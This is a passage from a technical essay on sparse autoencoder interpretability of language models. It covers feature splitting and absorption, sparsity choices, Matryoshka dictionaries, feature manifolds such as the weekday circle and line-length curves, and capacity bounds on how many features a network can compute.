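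The same SAEs largely missed another property that the model uses, the identity of the repeated name. In dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, at most 22 of the 216 names had recognizable latents. The directions for the repeated name were slightly shorter than those for the other name, and when the researchers weakened the other name's directions, more latents for the repeated name appeared. The objective therefore favoured whatever contributed most to the activations, and extra latents subdivided one property instead of covering another that the model uses.

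To test whether the objective alone could cause *over-splitting*, Makelov and colleagues built an artificial dataset in 100 dimensions. Each point is one of two opposite centres, each at a distance of 2 from the origin, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. The obvious description has two latents, one pointing towards each centre. They compared the best such SAE with one whose 1,000 latents pointed in directions drawn at random from the data. The larger SAE had a lower total loss at every value of λ they compared, and by their argument no amount of data would change this. SAEs that they trained with many latents on the same data also used many of them.

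The points have an average squared length of 104, of which 100 comes from noise and 4 from the centres. The two latents can account for at most about 5 of this, the 4 from the centres and 1 from noise along the same line. Almost everything left to reconstruct is noise, so extra latents lower the loss by fitting some of it.

A lower loss is therefore weak evidence that extra latents are discoveries, and finding similar latents in repeated training runs is not enough either. In GPT-2 Small, the over-split latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would explain. They might follow some regularity that the researchers could not name, but the model does not necessarily use it. Bricken and colleagues had better grounds for treating the base64 split as a discovery, because they could identify what distinguished the three latents.

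### When a specific latent absorbs a general one

Sparsity also affects features that form a hierarchy. If a network represents both the word "short" and the property of starting with S, both features are active whenever that word appears. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) showed that an SAE can merge the general direction into the specific latent, so that only the specific latent activates on that word. They call this *feature absorption*.

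They first produced it with four artificial features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one feature, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The child's latent then pointed in the combined direction of both features, and the parent's latent was active only when the child was absent.

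Absorption lowers the loss without harming the reconstruction. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with the parent alone. Let δ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. On an input with both features, the child's latent has an activation of 1 and supplies a fraction δ of the parent's direction. The parent's latent needs to supply only the remaining 1 − δ. The average sparsity cost is

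cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. This calculation lets the child's direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent's, which makes absorption look cheaper than it is. If every direction has length one, the cost of an input with both features falls from 2 to 1.41, not from 2 to 1. Absorption still lowers the loss, by exactly as much as a "blue square" latent does. The toy experiment thus shows in a trained SAE what Dorrell later proved about optimal dictionaries, which cannot keep a latent that is active only when another one is.

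Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The researchers also obtained a direction for "starts with S" from a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. The "short" latent pointed about a fifth as far along this direction as the general latent, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

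They then deleted the "short" latent's contribution while the model was naming the word's first letter, which changed the answer far more than deleting any other latent. Once they had removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the same direction for "short" as for other words starting with S, even though the dictionary represented "short" separately.

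They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Ordinary splitting also became more common as dictionaries became sparser. In one SAE, "starts with L" had split into separate latents for capital and lower-case L, which does little harm because both are easy to find. Absorption is more misleading, because an analyst looking at the general latent's strongest examples would see nothing wrong.

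Peng and colleagues found a nearly complete latent for words starting with "a". It may have escaped absorption because their looser limit on active latents removed much of the incentive for it. Absorption also depends on a hierarchy that already exists in the data, such as the fact that "short" always starts with S. The SAE's objective then causes the gap in the general latent.

### The wrong sparsity with the right number of latents

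A dictionary with exactly the right number of latents can still have the wrong ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features and varied L0.

The simplest dataset had five features at right angles. Each was present on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2, and the fifth feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features, but when the L0 was 1.8, the latents for the other four each took on part of the fifth feature's direction, even though training had started from the correct answer. When the correlations were negative, those latents took on a negative part of that direction. A real SAE might therefore include a negative amount of "Harry Potter" in a latent for French poetry, just because the two rarely appear together.

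A larger dataset had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features under the same limit had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that measure they would have rejected the correct dictionary here. Every latent was a mixture with an L0 of 5, whereas many were still correct with an L0 of 18.

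Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also looked for signs of the right L0 in language models. If each latent contains only one feature, its direction should have little in common with most activations, because most inputs lack that feature. They measured this overlap for the less relevant latents, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on more than 100 tasks that tested how well a few latents could detect a known property.

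The signs were less clear than in the artificial data. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the overlap stayed low over a wide range of L0 values and had no obvious minimum. In another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others, so a single L0 may be too crude for the whole dictionary.

The GPT-2 Small SAEs in which Leask and colleagues found composites had L0 values between 35 and 44. The best value for GPT-2 Small may be lower than for the larger models, but if 35 to 44 is too low, it would have encouraged composites. Peng and colleagues similarly suspect that too tight a limit on active latents is the main cause of splitting. These results make it harder to treat composites as evidence that a network has no definite features, but they do not show that it has any, because the artificial data contained true features by design.

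### Different random seeds

If the data determine a single best dictionary and training reliably finds it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn the same latents. Published figures for this overlap vary widely. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which standard SAEs shared as little as 30 per cent of their latents. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a match in another SAE of the same size, and Peng and colleagues found 87 per cent for one of their dictionaries.

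Song and colleagues report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which have a fixed number of active latents, trained on language-model activations. To compute it, they pair every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, choose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, and average the cosines. The other two studies instead report the share of latents that passed a similarity threshold of 0.7. The figures also come from different models and kinds of SAE, so they do not give a single rate of agreement.

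Song and colleagues argue that better methods can achieve high agreement. They generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active on each input. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features, and standard SAEs scored 0.63. Song and colleagues explain the difference with a uniqueness theorem. Like Peng and colleagues' theorem, it assumes that each activation has only one description that uses at most k directions. If two dictionaries meet this assumption and both describe sufficiently varied data exactly, they can differ only in the order and scale of their directions.

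For 16 features with 3 active, the theorem's condition that the data be "varied enough" requires a suitable set of 940,800 examples, but the experiment used 50,000. TopK SAEs succeeded anyway, which is encouraging, but the theorem cannot fully explain why. They also had the correct number of latents and the correct number active, numbers that nobody knows for a language model.

Standard SAEs did poorly in this experiment even though there were true features to find, so disagreement between seeds does not show that a network lacks definite features. Agreement between seeds does not establish the granularity of the network's features either, because the over-split latents that Makelov and colleagues found also recurred to some extent.

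### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka autoencoders*, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the objective so that one training run covers several dictionary sizes. The analyst chooses increasing sizes m₁, m₂ and so on. The first m₁ latents have to rebuild the activation on their own, and so do the first m₂, up to the full dictionary:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + sparsity penalty

Here x̂ⱼ is the activation reconstructed from the first mⱼ latents. Some versions limit the number of active latents instead of adding a penalty. Either way, the early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, which pushes them towards general features.

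This increases the penalty for absorption. Suppose a parent's latent is in the inner dictionary and its child's is only in the outer one, and both features have strength 1. If the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child appears, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing on those inputs and has a squared error of 2. If the parent's latent stays active, the error is only 1. Complete absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ but adds 1 to the error, so it now lowers the loss only if λ is above about 1.7. A small degree of absorption can still lower the loss.

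The inner dictionary is deliberately small, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe earlier work showing that SAEs with too few latents mix correlated features together. In the experiment with four artificial features, the parent was present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent. If one latent has to represent both features as accurately as possible, its best direction is about 13 degrees from the parent's, towards the child's. Nesting can therefore keep the general latent active where it should be, but it can also tilt that latent's direction.

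A nested dictionary always has levels because the analyst specifies them before training. For the two sets of eight points, nested dictionaries of one, two and three fixed entries would add 100, 10 and 1, in that order, for the first set, and 4, 2 and 1 for the evenly spaced set. The entries go from coarse to fine in both cases, although only the first set has visible groups.

An analyst could test whether the levels come from the network by changing the nested sizes and training again. If the same general latents came first each time, and the error dropped sharply at the same points, the order would be unlikely to come from the chosen sizes. If latents moved from one level to another whenever the sizes changed, the levels would come from the training setup. Ordinary SAEs of the same sizes would be a further check, since their objective doesn't favour any order.

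## Whether the underlying variables are discrete or continuous

Merging and composites both explain splitting by assuming separate features that a dictionary groups badly. But splitting can also happen without them. If a network represents temperature as a continuous quantity, an SAE can divide the range into "cold" and "hot" or into twenty narrower bands, and neither division is the correct one.

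A *feature manifold* is a curve or surface of activations that encodes a continuous quantity. Its dimension, d, is the number of quantities that can vary separately, such as one for temperature and two for a position on a map. No finite list of latents corresponds to the values along a manifold, so something other than those values must determine how many latents an SAE uses.

### How many latents cover a circle

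Suppose an analyst wants every point on a manifold to lie within a distance ε of some dictionary entry. On a curve, each entry covers a stretch of length 2ε, so halving ε doubles the number of entries. On a surface, each entry covers a patch with an area proportional to ε², so halving ε quadruples the number. In general,

number of entries ∝ (1/ε)^d

For a six-dimensional manifold, halving the error takes 64 times as many entries. The formula sets no upper limit on the number of entries, although a network's limited precision would eventually make further divisions meaningless.

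A circle of radius one, centred on zero, shows that the error is only part of the story. Take K evenly spaced directions and let one be active at a time, in any amount. The best approximation to a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction leaves an error of sin φ. The worst points lie halfway between two neighbouring directions, so

worst error = sin(π/K)

The error is 0.43 for 7 directions, 0.11 for 28 and 0.03 for 112. Each fourfold increase in K, the number of directions, divides the error by about four, as the covering formula predicts for a curve.

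If two latents can be active at once, three directions 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, because each point is a non-negative combination of the two directions it lies between. The same circle can therefore need three latents or more than a hundred, depending on how many latents the analyst allows to be active at once and how much error the analyst accepts.

Adding latents beyond three lowers the standard loss even when the reconstruction error is already zero, because it lowers the sparsity penalty. With K directions and the two nearest ones active, the total activation averages tan(π/K)/(π/K) around the circle. This average is 1.65 for 3 directions, 1.07 for 7 and 1.004 for 28, so each extra latent lowers the penalty by less than the one before.

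The boundaries between features are no more fixed than their number. If activations fill the circle evenly, rotating all the dictionary's directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that this freedom helps explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents.

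### Weekdays, months and line lengths

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for manifolds by grouping SAE latents by cosine similarity, rebuilding activations from one group at a time and looking at the resulting shapes. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents pointing in similar directions, because the sparsity penalty discourages activating two at once. In GPT-2 Small, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger language model, also had circles for days and months.

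To test whether models use such circles, the researchers set problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circles too but solved only 8 weekday and 10 month problems, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic with them.

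Weekdays are an awkward example of a continuous variable, since there are only seven. Engels and colleagues noted that the activations clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. But when they wrote "very early on Monday", the activation in a late layer of Mistral 7B moved towards Sunday, and when they wrote "very late on Monday", it moved towards Tuesday, as it would if the circle represented time continuously.

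The length of a line of text can take many more values. Some documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model that predicts such text has to estimate when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published October 2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six perpendicular directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation among them.

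The model uses this curve to predict line endings. When the researchers replaced the part of an activation that encoded one count with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of whether the line would end. They also found that some attention heads, which carry information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it aligns with a similar curve for the line width when the line is nearly full. This would not be possible if the count were stored along a single straight direction, because a linear operation could only stretch or shift it.

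Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through a dictionary of ten million latents, trained with a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Only ten latents tracked the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlapped so that two were active at most counts. Together the ten closely rebuilt all 150 averages, much as a few directions rebuild a circle when two can be active at once.

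Dictionaries of three different sizes divided the count into very similar ranges, and Gurnee and colleagues call this division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, gives the latents a fixed point from which to develop. A circle has no such starting point. The similar ranges are good evidence that a continuous variable need not produce endless splitting, although they come from one variable in one model.

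Some splitting did occur, but along a different variable. Three latents were all active between about 20 and 45 characters. One responded at every line width, another responded more strongly on wide lines, and the third responded more strongly near the end of the line.

### When extra latents tile a manifold

A larger dictionary can use its extra latents to divide a manifold more finely, which researchers call *tiling*, or to represent rarer features that it had missed. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a choice of how to spend a budget. A dictionary of N latents assigns nᵢ of them to feature i so as to minimize

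Σᵢ pᵢ L(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = N

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is present, and L(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it has nᵢ latents.

If every feature is simply present or absent, one latent represents it fully, so a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of N latents then gives one to each of the N most common features. On a manifold, the loss may fall gradually with the number of latents n, as n^(−β). With a smaller β, extra latents reduce the loss by less at first, but this benefit shrinks more slowly as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues also assume that a feature's frequency falls with its rank i as i^(−(1+α)).

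At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain. The benefit of one more latent, which is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^(−β−1), must therefore be the same for every feature, and nᵢ is proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). Common features get more latents, and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

- If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
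- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and tiling takes up an ever larger share of the dictionary.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 25 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to cause the problem. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were either present or absent, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

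Nobody knows the exponents for a language model. To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension of the space containing the manifold. The SAE had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis.

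The one-step formula that computes an SAE's amounts probably explains the difference. Suppose that, at a distance of 1 from the centre, a latent is active for points within 15 degrees of its direction. With the same threshold, it is active within 61 degrees at a distance of 2 and never active at a distance of 0.5. A latent therefore cannot cover the same narrow slice of a manifold at every strength.

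Features in language models vary in strength. The weekday circle in GPT-2 is closer to a cone, whose radius grows with the intensity of the representation. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument that manifolds do not absorb most of the latents in real dictionaries.

Their attempt to estimate α is less convincing. They ranked the latents of two public SAEs for Gemma 2 by activation frequency and found that frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to imply an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the model defines the exponent as −(1+α), so these exponents would make α negative, which the model does not allow. They also note that latent frequencies may differ from feature frequencies, partly because of tiling.

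A more direct check is to look for latents that point in nearly the same direction. With 28 directions spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.97. In some of the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour that close. In the one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined further, those neighbours did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against latents tiling simple curves very finely, but a manifold with more dimensions could hold many latents without placing them so close together.

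Coarser fragmentation does seem common. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as days, years, colours and temperature. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the small, fixed group that an efficient dictionary would use to span the space containing each manifold. Many latents were active over only part of the manifold.

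They also made artificial data from 48 known manifolds. Small groups of latents captured the manifolds best when each input had about four active latents. With fewer, the manifolds were split across unrelated groups, and with more, many redundant latents were active at every point. The sparsity setting can thus determine whether an analyst sees the same manifold as one compact object or as many fragments.

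### The manifold as the unit

Someone who believes in a definite set of features can accept all of this and count manifolds instead of directions. Engels and colleagues propose that an activation is a sum

x = Σᵢ Vᵢ fᵢ

in which fᵢ is a point in a space of one or a few dimensions, and Vᵢ places that space within the layer's activations. The weekday circle then counts as one feature, however many latents an SAE uses to cover it. Bhalla and colleagues likewise argue that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability. Gurnee and colleagues found that thinking in terms of manifolds made the line-break mechanism much simpler to describe than thinking in terms of many interacting latents.

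This change removes the dependence on ε, but it requires a new theory. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues cannot describe a circle centred on zero. Opposite points sum to zero, so adding their two descriptions would give a combination of at most 2K directions, with non-zero amounts, that also sums to zero. The condition with γ rules out any such combination. (A circle that lies to one side of zero, as on the surface of a cone, avoids this problem.) The theorem that atoms are unique therefore does not carry over to manifolds without further work.

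Researchers who favor larger units also need a way to tell one manifold from two. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that vary independently, or into parts that do not occur together, as with different breeds of dog. A full circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical positions are not independent (knowing one leaves at most two possibilities for the other) and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

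Real activations never fit these definitions exactly, so the researchers measure how reducible a feature is, and an analyst has to choose a cutoff. The measurement also depends on whether the variable is continuous. If the weekday circle consists of seven exact points, a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data, which makes the feature look more like a mixture of simpler ones than a full ring would.

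The boundaries between manifolds are uncertain in other cases too. Most of the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained had some latents for the last digit of a year, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The network could have one manifold for years or separate variables for digit and decade. Similarly, the line-length latents that also depended on line width could belong to a surface that represents both quantities. Choosing larger units therefore makes the number of features less sensitive to the dictionary, but it doesn't settle where one feature ends and another begins.

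### Nearly continuous, or discrete and very similar

A sceptic might say there is no real difference between one nearly continuous feature and many very similar discrete features. Computers store activations with finite precision, so every variable in a network is strictly discrete. Replacing the stored numbers with exact real numbers would barely change the network's behaviour, so every variable is also nearly continuous.

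This is true of the stored numbers, but the two hypotheses still predict different measurements. If a variable is continuous in the relevant sense, some inputs should produce activations between any two typical values, and later layers should treat an activation halfway between two values as an intermediate value. If the network has a few discrete states, few activations should fall between them, and changing an activation should have little effect until it nears a boundary between states.

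Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made both kinds of measurement on the weekday circle, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days, then moved activations along it at a constant speed in layer 2. Layer 28 and the model's output changed in steps, slowly near each day and rapidly in between. They also measured how strongly layer 28 responded to small disturbances in layer 2. The response was weakest at the seven days, and these regions of low sensitivity extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel.

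An earlier result had suggested that the variables are continuous. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along an activation manifold match distances between the outputs that its points produce. Gupta and colleagues also saw the output change fairly smoothly when they moved activations in layer 28, close to the output, but on the same prompts it changed in steps when they moved activations in layer 2. Changes in a late layer affect the output quite directly, so a smooth response there does not show that the model treats the points between two days as meaningful.

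They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps, and tested time of day because of what Engels and colleagues had found. In sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days, a time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents time of day almost entirely outside the weekday circle.

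Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. Their activations mostly stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards as the odds became more even.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended with a day of the week. Activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. To find out why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. They found that the preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once they subtracted this shift, the spread fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate clusters.

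These results favour seven discrete states, though the sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence than the rest. Researchers do not fully understand why natural activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity. The pattern also shrank, but did not disappear, when the researchers excluded the names of the days from the output, so part of it came from the model's tendency to predict those words. Weekdays were also a likely place to find discrete states, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

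The analyst therefore did not choose the number seven for weekdays, and a dictionary that divided the circle more finely would mostly be separating differences in context. The character counts that measure line length are also whole numbers, but the model does not keep neighbouring counts clearly apart. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the counts from the activations were typically off by about five characters. The ten latents that cover the curve could still reflect ten states in the model, or they could be a convenient way for a dictionary to reconstruct a smooth curve. Low sensitivity at the centre of each latent's range would support the first explanation, and an even response along the curve would support the second.

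## What a network's finite capacity settles

A dictionary could in principle divide a smooth curve of line lengths into ever shorter stretches, but a network cannot compute a separate feature for each one. A network has finitely many weights, each stored with limited precision, so it can compute only finitely many distinct features. Beyond some dictionary size, extra latents cannot correspond to further features that the network computes. The network's size sets this limit. If this argument is right, the clustering view is wrong in one respect, because the splitting of real features must end at a point the analyst does not choose.

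Finiteness alone sets a very weak limit on the number of features. A layer of 512 neurons with 8 bits per neuron has 2^4,096 (about 10^1,233) possible activations, and every way of sorting them into two groups is a possible yes-or-no property. The argument depends on a much lower limit, the network's *capacity*, which is the largest number of features that a network of its size can compute within a given error. The argument therefore depends on how fast capacity grows with the number of neurons.

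### Storing features takes little room

A layer that only has to store features has room for an enormous number of them, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. By a standard estimate, n dimensions can hold about e^(nε²/4) directions if the cosine between any two must lie between −ε and ε. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.2, that is more than 10^17 directions, and doubling the number of dimensions squares the estimate.

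The features also remain readable if only a few are active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that storing which of m′ features are active takes a number of neurons that grows only as log m′, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. They add that no earlier evidence suggested a lower limit. Storage therefore puts almost no practical limit on how finely a network's activity could divide into features.

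But each layer also has to produce new features from the ones it receives, and Adler and Shavit prove that this takes far more neurons than storing features does.

### Counting the functions that weights can specify

They consider two kinds of task, both using features that are either present or absent. In the first, a network receives a list of features and has to return them in a different order. In the second, each output is the AND of two inputs, so it is active only when both are. For example, a network might combine "base64" and "digit" into "digit in base64". The architecture is the same for every task, and the weights determine which task the network performs.

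The lower limit on the number of weights comes from counting. If the weights take up B bits in total, they have at most 2^B possible settings, so one architecture can perform at most 2^B different tasks. A list of 1,000 features can be arranged in 1,000! orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1). An architecture that can produce all of them needs

2^B ≥ 1,000!, and therefore B ≥ log₂(1,000!) ≈ 8,530 bits

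For m′ features, log₂(m′!) is roughly m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′, so the number of bits grows in proportion to m′ log m′. The same count applies to ANDs, because a fixed list of m′ pairs also has m′! possible orders. The count holds regardless of the number of layers, the connections between neurons or how each neuron responds.

Real networks make mistakes, which weakens the bound because one setting of the weights might be accurate enough for two different tasks. Adler and Shavit allow a network to be wrong on at most a share ε of the inputs, and select a set of orders in which any two disagree on more than 2ε of the inputs. A network within that error limit is always closer to the intended order than to any other in the set, so each order still needs its own weights. The set contains at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orders. With 1,000 features and errors on 10 per cent of the inputs, that is at least 800!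 orders, and distinguishing that many requires about 6,570 bits.

To turn bits into neurons, suppose that a network has a fixed number of layers with n neurons each and a fixed number of bits per weight. A layer that reads from n neurons and writes to n neurons has n² weights, so the total number of bits grows as n². It has to be at least of the order of m′ log m′, which gives

n ≥ c√(m′ log m′), or equivalently m′ ≤ C n²/log n

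where c and C are constants that depend on the number of layers and the precision of the weights.

Networks can come close to this limit. Adler and Shavit construct networks that compute any list of m′ ANDs without error using about √m′ log m′ neurons, as long as no more than two inputs are active at once. When each input appears in only a few pairs, the method assigns each output a small random set of neurons and sends both of that output's inputs to those neurons. Each neuron adds the two signals and subtracts 1, so it responds only if both inputs are active. Because the sets overlap, there is some stray activity, which the network removes by averaging over each set and rounding the results. Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same arrangement in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

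The construction requires many more neurons when more inputs are active. For v active inputs, the number increases by a factor of about v × 2^v, multiplied by a logarithm. When v is ten, v × 2^v is already about 10,000. The limit may therefore be far above what a network can achieve when hundreds of features are active together.

### Why the formula does not count a real model's features

For a layer of 4,096 neurons, n²/log₂ n is about 1.4 million. Doubling the layer to 8,192 neurons multiplies this by 3.7, to 5.2 million, while the storage estimate would rise from more than 10^17 to more than 10^34.

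The formula shows how the limit grows, but 1.4 million is not an estimate for any model, because the formula leaves out the constants. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 changes the result to 2 million. Counting the bits explicitly gives a much higher limit. Two 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrices with 16 bits per weight contain about 537 million bits, enough to specify any ordering of about 23 million features.

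Using the formula to judge a dictionary would also be a mistake. The largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, where n²/log₂ n is about 29,000. The difference does not make 100,000 of the latents spurious, because the missing constants could account for it and latents need not match features that the network computes separately. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, caution against treating the sizes of SAE dictionaries as measures of how much a network can compute.

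A more serious problem is that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a large family. A trained language model computes a single function from such a family, and one function can be much simpler than the average. For example, reversing a list of 1,000 features is one of 1,000! possible reorderings, but it takes only a short sentence to describe. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this objection and reply that the bound concerns what an architecture can express before training.

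They suggest how to extend it to language models. Shuffling the words of a training text in different ways gives a huge number of possible training sets. If any two sufficiently different shuffles led to networks that behaved differently, an architecture trained on r words would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not attempt to prove this. Even if it were true, it would concern the number of different networks training could produce, and someone would still have to relate that number to features.

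The bound also depends on the outputs having a specified order. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and specifying which 1,000 of them to compute takes about 3,590 bits. Specifying their order takes another 8,530. If order does not matter and some errors are allowed, the proven minimum is proportional to m′ instead of m′ log m′. The limit on features then rises from about n²/log n to about n², which is still far below exponential. This limit applies only if the network computes at most half of all possible pairs.

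### Computing every pair at once

A network that computes every pair of inputs does not have to select among them, and it can avoid the limit altogether. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. The obvious method uses one neuron for each pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs, whereas the paper's method shares neurons between pairs.

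Each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero, so it responds only when at least two inputs in its subset are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to two particular inputs shows whether both are active.

Suppose 100 neurons are connected to both "dog" and "plural". If those are the only active features, all 100 neurons output 1, and the average is 1. If "dog" and "French" are active instead, a neuron in this group responds only if it is also connected to "French". If five are, the average is 0.05, which rounds to 0, correctly indicating that "dog" and "plural" are not both active. The method works because few features are active at once, so such coincidences remain rare.

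For a fixed number of active inputs, the number of shared neurons grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of m, the number of inputs. This saves neurons only when m is large. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, we find that the shared neurons outnumber the pairs of inputs until m reaches roughly 100,000.

If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem requires about √m neurons for m inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper's summary gives the weaker figure of m^(2/3). A layer of n neurons could then handle about n² inputs and make about n⁴/2 ANDs readable. This seems to contradict a limit of n²/log n.

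Researchers disagree about how to reconcile the two results. Borobia and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a readout must approximate each feature's value or only identify which features are present. Shi and colleagues object that this cannot be the whole explanation. Each feature's true value is 0 or 1, so rounding an approximation that is always off by less than 1/2 shows exactly which features are present.

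Shi and colleagues instead point to differences in the tasks and in which resources are counted. The counting argument supports their view. "Compute every pair" is a single task, so selecting it from a family of tasks takes no bits. The method also needs a separate readout for each pair. These readouts contain the information about which answer belongs to which pair, but the layer's neuron count doesn't include them.

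The limit that matters for granularity depends on whether a feature only has to be readable or has to be used in the network's next computation. A following layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so it cannot make an arbitrary selection from the n⁴/2 available ANDs. If a feature must be something the network computes with, being readable would not be enough for most of these ANDs to qualify.

### Four different numbers of features

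Shi and colleagues conclude that "How many features does a model have?" is not yet a precise question. They distinguish the number of features a layer can represent, the number a decoder can read together, the number a network can compute, and the number of latents in a dictionary. In the table, k is the largest number of features active on one input.

| Number | What it counts | How it depends on the number of neurons, n |
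|---|---|---|
| Representable features | Directions with small overlaps | Can grow exponentially with n |
| Jointly readable features | Features that one decoder can read from the same activation | Can grow exponentially with about n/k² for a linear decoder, or n/k for a decoder that searches for a sparse explanation |
| Computable features | Outputs that one architecture can be set to produce in any order | At most about n²/log n |
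| Dictionary size | Latents in an SAE | The analyst chooses it |

The second row depends on the decoder as well as the network. If twice as many features can be active at once, a single linear map needs roughly four times as many neurons to read them all. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of directions needs only about twice as many neurons, if the directions are suitable.

These numbers can differ greatly in practice. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published weight matrices, 24 from SAEs and 16 from layers of a language model, and treated each column as a feature direction. For each matrix, they calculated a number of simultaneously active features at which at least one feature could not be reliably detected by any linear rule. This number ranged from 13 to 45, although the matrices contained thousands of directions or more. For the same number of random directions,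 it was higher by 4 to 40.

This worst-case result covers every combination of active features, including many that no text would produce, so a linear rule might work well on ordinary inputs. But it is a reason not to assume that anything can read a million features from the layer at once just because a dictionary has a million latents.

The finite-capacity argument depends on the third row, because the first two rows allow far more features than there are latents in any dictionary, and the analyst sets the value in the fourth.

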